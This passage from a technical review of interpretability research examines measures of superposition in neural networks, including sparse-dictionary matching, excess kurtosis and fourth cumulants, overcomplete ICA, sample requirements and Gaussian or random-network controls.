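A dictionary entry can also match a feature's direction without detecting the feature. For each feature, Bal checked whether removing the matched entry's contribution affected the network's output. Removal had no effect for 2 of the 22 matched entries in a well-trained dictionary and 17 of the 22 in a degraded one, because those entries never activated when the feature was present.

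Pairs of features with opposite directions explain part of the problem. If their directions are w and −w, an entry along w matches both when the comparison ignores signs, but its ReLU lets it respond to only one. F then misses a feature that the geometric comparison counts as recovered. Networks tend to learn such pairs at moderate sparsity, so this error is likely to occur where superposition first appears.

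Bal also used 83 hand-written concepts to test a published dictionary for GPT-2 small. Only 7 concepts had a close match, and one of the 7 matched entries did not respond to its concept. A few entries were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. The dictionary may lack entries for those concepts, or the estimated concept directions may be poor.

Standard evaluations may not detect these failures. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues, who constrained dictionaries so that their directions barely moved from random starting values. These dictionaries scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the entries match a network's features one to one, which a feature count requires. Dictionaries trained on networks with random weights raise a similar concern.

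### Adversarial training as a test case

In adversarial training, a network also trains on inputs slightly altered to cause errors, so that it learns to resist such changes. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to these inputs, which implies that adversarial training should reduce superposition. Two studies tested this prediction with different measures.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used ‖W‖_F²/m to measure superposition in toy autoencoders with 100 features and 20 dimensions. At all four sparsity levels tested (0.78 to 0.90), the score was lower after adversarial training, and the networks represented fewer features. Elimadi chose this range because the effect appears there. At a sparsity of 0.98 or more, networks represented every feature with or without adversarial training.

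A second experiment used 30 strong features, with values multiplied by 6, and 70 weak features, with values multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level. Without adversarial training, networks at the two highest sparsity levels dropped none.

The size of the changes makes this result less surprising. Elimadi allowed changes as large as a tenth of the average input length. At a sparsity of 0.90, that limit is about 0.9, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attack could completely overwrite a weak feature. The experiment shows that networks drop features whose values they can't rely on, but the choice of strengths largely determined which features those were.

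*Superposition as Lossy Compression* found that adversarial training did not consistently reduce F in image classifiers. It raised F by up to 100% on two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. F was more likely to rise in wider networks. In ResNet-18, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones. The paper concludes that adversarial training adds defensive features to networks with spare capacity and removes features from networks without it.

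The findings are compatible, because Elimadi's networks had five features competing for each dimension. But the measures could also give different results for the same network. If the five features in the unequal pentagon became equally active, F would rise from 1.59 to 5 and ψ from 0.80 to 2.5, while ‖W‖_F²/m would stay at 2.5. An increase in F after adversarial training could therefore mean that the network has added features or that it uses the existing ones more evenly. Elimadi suggests using sparse autoencoders to test the toy-model account on real networks. That test would need to distinguish these two possibilities.

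The table compares what each measure requires and where it fails. The last row describes the direct test of feature packing, in which a researcher who knows the feature values counts how many of them a decoder can recover.

| Measure | Input | Main assumption | Cost | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR(Σ) | Activations | A known model of the feature directions and statistics | One pass over the data | Fits any number of features from m upwards; affected by correlated and rare features |
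| ‖W‖_F²/m | Feature directions | Represented features have length 1 | A sum over the weights | Longer or shorter directions; indistinguishable features |
| D_i | Feature directions | Directions are known for all features | All pairwise overlaps | Does not test recovery |
| r/m | Feature directions | Represented features have equal lengths | A sum over the weights | Unequal lengths; indistinguishable features |
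| Superposition index and Welch-normalised overlap | Activations and labels | Labels cover all features | One probe or class average per concept | Unlabelled features; high values possible with few features per dimension |
| ψ | Activations and a sparse autoencoder | Each entry is one feature, and features have similar shares of activation | Training a second network | Split or missing features; unequal shares; dependence on settings and starting weights |
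| Recoverable features per dimension | Activations and true feature values | A chosen decoder class and tolerance | Fitting and testing a decoder | Unavailable when the features are unknown |

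## Information beyond the covariance matrix: higher moments and surrogate data

Two perpendicular features and a regular pentagon of features can give a pair of neurons the same covariance matrix up to scale. If the features are rare and take both signs, though, most nonzero activations in a scatter plot fall on two lines for the perpendicular features and five for the pentagon. The covariance matrix loses this pattern because it averages products of only two activations, while averages of products of four activations keep part of it.

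### Excess kurtosis

The excess kurtosis of a variable x with mean μ and variance σ² is

E[(x − μ)⁴] / σ⁴ − 3

Excess kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian variable and high for one that is usually near its mean but occasionally far from it, as a rare feature is. Multiplying it by σ⁴ gives the fourth cumulant, κ = E[(x − μ)⁴] − 3σ⁴. Fourth cumulants of independent variables add. For independent x and y with mean zero, expanding E[(x + y)⁴] and 3(σ_x² + σ_y²)² produces the same cross term, 6σ_x²σ_y², which cancels in the subtraction. Multiplying a variable by c multiplies its fourth cumulant by c⁴.

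The activation along a unit direction u is the sum of the terms f_i (u·w_i). If the features are independent and feature i has fourth cumulant κ_i, then

κ(u·h) = sum over i of κ_i (u·w_i)⁴

The variance along u is a similar sum with squares instead of fourth powers, so codes with the same covariance matrix can have different fourth cumulants.

For example, suppose each feature is 1 with probability 0.025, −1 with probability 0.025, and 0 otherwise. Its variance and fourth moment are both 0.05, so κ = 0.05 − 3 × 0.05² = 0.0425 and the excess kurtosis is 0.0425/0.05² = 17. With two perpendicular features, the excess kurtosis is 17 along either feature direction. At 45° to both, each (u·w_i)⁴ is 1/4, so κ falls by half while the variance stays the same, and the excess kurtosis is 8.5. For the pentagon, the squares (u·w_i)² add up to 2.5 and the fourth powers to 1.875 for every direction u,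 so the excess kurtosis is always 17 × 1.875/2.5² = 5.1.

The table adds three more layers, each with a covariance matrix proportional to the identity.

| Layer with two neurons | PR(Σ) | Excess kurtosis at 0° | Excess kurtosis at 45° | Recoverable features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular features, each active 5% of the time | 2 | 17 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Pentagon, each feature active 5% of the time | 2 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
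| Regular heptagon, each feature active 3.7% of the time | 2 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Two perpendicular Gaussian features, both on together 37% of the time | 2 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 1 |
| Two independent Gaussian features | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The participation ratio is the same in every row. Kurtosis separates the perpendicular rare features from the pentagon, but not the pentagon from the heptagon. For d evenly spaced lines in a plane, with d at least 3, the excess kurtosis is 3/(2d) times that of a single feature. If we knew that a single feature had an excess kurtosis of 17, we could work out that d = 5. But a feature that is active with probability p has an excess kurtosis of 1/p − 3, so more features that are each rarer can give the same kurtosis. If the heptagon's features take the values ±0.978 when active, the pentagon and heptagon have the same moments up to the fifth.

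### A lower bound that depends on independence

Fourth cumulants can still give a lower bound on the number of features, and it can exceed the number of neurons. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) gives the standard formula for four neurons a, b, c and e with mean zero:

E[h_a h_b h_c h_e] − Σ_ab Σ_ce − Σ_ac Σ_be − Σ_ae Σ_bc

These values can be arranged in a square matrix with a row and a column for every pair of neurons, including each neuron paired with itself. Each independent feature adds a matrix of rank at most 1, so the rank of the sum cannot exceed d. This rank can reach m(m + 1)/2, whereas the rank of Σ cannot exceed m. It is 2 for the perpendicular rare features and 3 for the pentagon. If the features are independent, the pentagon's fourth moments therefore show that two neurons carry at least three features.

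The proof fails if the features are not independent. In the fourth row of the table, two perpendicular Gaussian features switch on and off together. They are uncorrelated but not independent, and their fourth cumulants have the same pattern as the pentagon's, with rank 3. Anything that makes activation vectors vary in length from token to token has a similar effect, so high kurtosis in every direction is poor evidence of superposition in a language model.

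The full distribution separates all these layers. In the pentagon, exactly one feature is active in 90% of the nonzero activations, so those activations lie on five lines. In the heptagon, about 89% lie on seven lines. Activations from the paired Gaussian features point in every direction equally often. Low moments don't capture these differences because they vary too smoothly with direction. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for q evenly spaced lines and symmetric features, rotating the whole arrangement leaves every cumulant below order 2q unchanged. The pentagon's moments below order ten, including the fourth, therefore contain no information about where its five directions point.

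### Recovering the directions from samples

Independent component analysis (ICA) estimates W from samples of h = Wf by assuming that the features are independent. The overcomplete version allows more features than dimensions. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) cites a 2004 theorem that applies when no feature is Gaussian. Under that condition, the distribution of h determines every feature direction, up to sign and length, if and only if no two directions lie on the same line. The theorem sets no limit on d. This is compatible with the earlier proof that Σ fits any number of features from m upwards, because that proof matched only the covariance matrix.

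Gaussian features are harder to identify because all their cumulants above the second are zero. With two or more of them, the directions are not identifiable. Wang and Seigal show that with exactly one, and directions in general position, the code is identifiable with up to m(m − 1)/2 features (130,816 in 512 dimensions) and not identifiable once d exceeds that number by more than one. For example, the earlier code with directions at 0°, 45° and 90° is not identifiable if the feature at 45° is Gaussian, because a different code with that direction moved to about 63° can produce exactly the same activations.

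Wang and Seigal's algorithm splits the table of fourth cumulants into one term for each non-Gaussian feature, then uses the covariance matrix to find the Gaussian one. If the feature directions are in general position, the split is unique for up to roughly m³/24 of them, or about 5.7 million for m = 512 neurons. The obstacle is the size of the table, which has 2.9 billion distinct entries, compared with 131,328 for Σ. Wang and Seigal tried the algorithm on synthetic data, image patches and protein measurements.

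Knowing W is not enough to recover the feature values. No linear decoder can recover more than m independent features, so recovering more requires a nonlinear decoder that uses sparsity. Shi and colleagues review the classical compressed sensing result that if at most k features are active at once and W is suitable, for example random, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(d/k) is enough for exact recovery.

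Independence is a strong assumption for features of text, where words on the same topic occur together. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) weakens it to pairwise mean independence, which requires that knowing one feature does not change the expected value of another. But its identifiability result assumes generic distributions and a square W, so it does not cover superposition, where there are more features than dimensions. The paired Gaussian features satisfy the weaker condition but are still not identifiable, because their distribution is unchanged by any rotation.

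### How many samples it takes

Xiao and colleagues studied ten features that lie along evenly spaced lines in a plane. The researcher knows the number of features, their lengths and their distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of 4. Only the rotation of the whole arrangement is unknown. Estimating the rotation to within 4.5° with 75% probability takes at least 60.3 million samples. Every direction has an excess kurtosis of 0.6, so the data are visibly non-Gaussian, but this value is the same at every rotation. As the number of features grows, each additional one multiplies the required number of samples by an average of between about 4.6 and 10.7.

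Sparse features do not require that many samples. In the distribution used by Xiao and colleagues, every feature is nonzero on every input, so no sample lies on a single feature's line. With rare features and no noise, a few hundred samples of the pentagon are enough to see its five lines. Packing ten features into two dimensions is also extreme.

A rough calculation gives a more moderate figure for a wider layer. Suppose 5,120 independent features, each with an excess kurtosis of 17, lie along random unit directions in 512 dimensions. The activations then have an excess kurtosis of about 0.15 along a feature's own direction and about 0.01 along a random direction. Feature directions therefore stand out, but a search for high-kurtosis directions also finds false peaks caused by individual samples. After rescaling to unit variance, a typical activation vector has a squared length of 512, so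 any one of n samples alone gives the direction through it an excess kurtosis of about 512²/n. With 100,000 samples this is 2.6, far above the features' 0.15, and it falls below 0.15 only after about 1.8 million samples. If each feature is instead active 0.1% of the time, its own direction has an excess kurtosis of 8.7, and the number of samples needed drops to about 30,000. Rare features contribute almost nothing to Σ but are the easiest to find from fourth moments, provided that the sample contains enough examples of each.

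Sparse autoencoders rely on sparsity instead of independence, and theoretical results on whether they recover the true features are mixed. Shi and colleagues cite one 2025 proof that a modified autoencoder recovers the features under an explicit model of the activations, and another that standard objectives do so only when the features are extremely sparse. They also describe a simulation by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and dictionaries of exactly the right size. Two common architectures explained 67% of the variance but matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8. A third architecture, TopK, matched 99.9% of them. The samples evidently contained enough information to recover nearly all the directions, but recovery depended on the algorithm.

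In real networks, the true features are unknown. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) looked for a kink in the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, which might have identified the correct dictionary. The curve was smooth, and the paper takes this as some evidence that no single sparse decomposition is correct.

### Gaussian surrogates

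A surrogate dataset keeps chosen properties of the original data and randomizes everything else. To keep only the mean and covariance, draw a vector z of independent standard Gaussian values for each sample and compute

h′ = μ + Σ^(1/2) z

The researcher then computes the same score on the activations and on the surrogate. Any score that is a function of Σ gives the same value on both, up to sampling error. The surrogate needs no superposition, since it can be written as at most m independent features along the perpendicular principal axes. So for every layer, there is a layer without superposition that has the same participation ratio, effective rank and mean squared correlation.

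Sampling error can still produce a spurious difference between the data and the surrogate. In an earlier example, 10,000 inputs with very uneven activation lengths gave an uncorrected participation ratio of 333 instead of 500. A surrogate drawn from that estimated covariance matrix would give about 323, because sampling biases the estimate a second time. If there are more samples than neurons, a linear transformation can make the surrogate's sample mean and covariance exactly match the data's, which removes this difference.

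Some scores that use more than Σ pass this test, and others fail. Excess kurtosis passes, because its standard error for 10,000 Gaussian samples is about 0.05, so the pentagon's value of 5.1 is far outside the range its surrogate would produce. The dictionary measure ψ from *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, the effective number of active entries divided by m, fails. The pentagon's features take both signs, so a ReLU dictionary needs ten entries. If the dictionary may use only one entry for each input, all ten have equal shares of the activation, which gives ψ = 5. The surrogate has no preferred directions, so the best ten entries spread evenly around the circle, and ψ is again 5. Reconstruction error does separate the two, because the dictionary leaves about 1% of the variance unexplained for the pentagon and 3.2% for the surrogate.

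The surrogate needs to match the full covariance matrix. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared artificial data in superposition with Gaussian data that had the same mean and standard deviation. Sparse autoencoders needed far fewer active entries to reconstruct the data in superposition equally well. The gap was smaller for GloVe word vectors. But matching only the mean and standard deviation leaves out correlations between neurons, which also make data easier to reconstruct. For example, if four neurons all copy one feature, the layer has no superposition, but it is still easier to reconstruct than a control with four independent neurons.

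Even a clear difference from a fully matched surrogate shows only that the activations are not Gaussian. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that clusters of activations could explain the success of sparse autoencoders. If a network places sentences by meaning, sentences about boats will lie close together, and so will sentences about blue things. A dictionary can describe these clusters well even if the network does not compute with a separate direction for each one.

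### Random networks and random dictionaries

Randomizing the network's weights instead tests how much of a result depends on training. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. They had a language model describe 100 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder, and measured how well the descriptions predicted where those latents were active.

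The scores for trained and randomized networks overlapped in the largest model, but in the smallest, the randomized networks scored noticeably lower. Scores were near chance only in a further control that gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector as input. One measure, the range of tokens an entry responded to, did distinguish trained from randomized networks. This range widened in later layers of the trained models, while entries in the randomized models mostly responded to only one or a few tokens.

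A random network can still have features in superposition, though. Heap and colleagues point out that if the input is x = Df, with more features than dimensions, then multiplying it by a random matrix A gives ADf, which has the same features along new directions. Similar scores for trained and random networks therefore suggest that the score does not depend on learned features, but they do not establish whether either network has features in superposition.

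Results on board games are much clearer because the researcher knows which properties to look for. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries for a transformer trained on chess moves scored 0.48 for how well single entries identified properties of the board, compared with 0.11 for a random transformer of the same design. For rebuilding the whole board from the entries, the scores were 0.85 and 0.01. Linear classifiers trained on the same activations reached 0.98 on both tests, so the dictionaries missed much of what the trained network represented.

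Korznikov and colleagues obtained the earlier result by randomizing part of the dictionary instead of the language model. According to Shi and colleagues, the partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for quality of automatic descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a concept from a single entry, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a fact without disturbing others. A feature count from a dictionary needs the same controls, because a count that stays about as high for a Gaussian surrogate or a partly random dictionary is not a count of the network's features.

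### Whether activations alone can certify superposition

Shi and colleagues assess fifty open questions about superposition and interpretability. They count Elhage and colleagues' question about a statistical test among three that need reformulating before anyone can answer them, because the verdict depends on which features are on the list, how accurately a decoder must recover them and which decoders are allowed.

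Apollo Research cites the finding that language models place the days of the week in order around a circle. Suppose the seven days are equally common and evenly spaced on a circle in a plane. If each day is a feature, the plane holds seven recoverable features, or 3.5 per dimension. If the features are instead the two coordinates of a position on the circle, there is one per dimension and no superposition. The activations are identical under both descriptions, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two.

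If we assume that the features are independent, we can test whether there are more features than dimensions. A fourth-cumulant matrix with rank above m means that there are, and with enough data, overcomplete ICA can estimate the feature directions. The test is only as reliable as the independence assumption, which correlated words and varying activation lengths both violate.

Shi and colleagues recommend measuring the packing degree directly for a stated list of features. One decoder that recovers more than m features with overlapping directions would be enough to show superposition for that list. Showing that superposition is absent is harder, because failing to recover the features does not rule out a better decoder, and a negative result would not cover features missing from the list. None of the trained networks in their survey has a reported packing degree.

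Board-game models come closest to having a usable list of properties, but a property on the list can be easy to predict even if the network doesn't represent it. In the chess study, dictionaries for an early layer scored 0.52 at rebuilding the board, although classifiers could recover little board information from that layer. When the researchers left out pieces still on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01.
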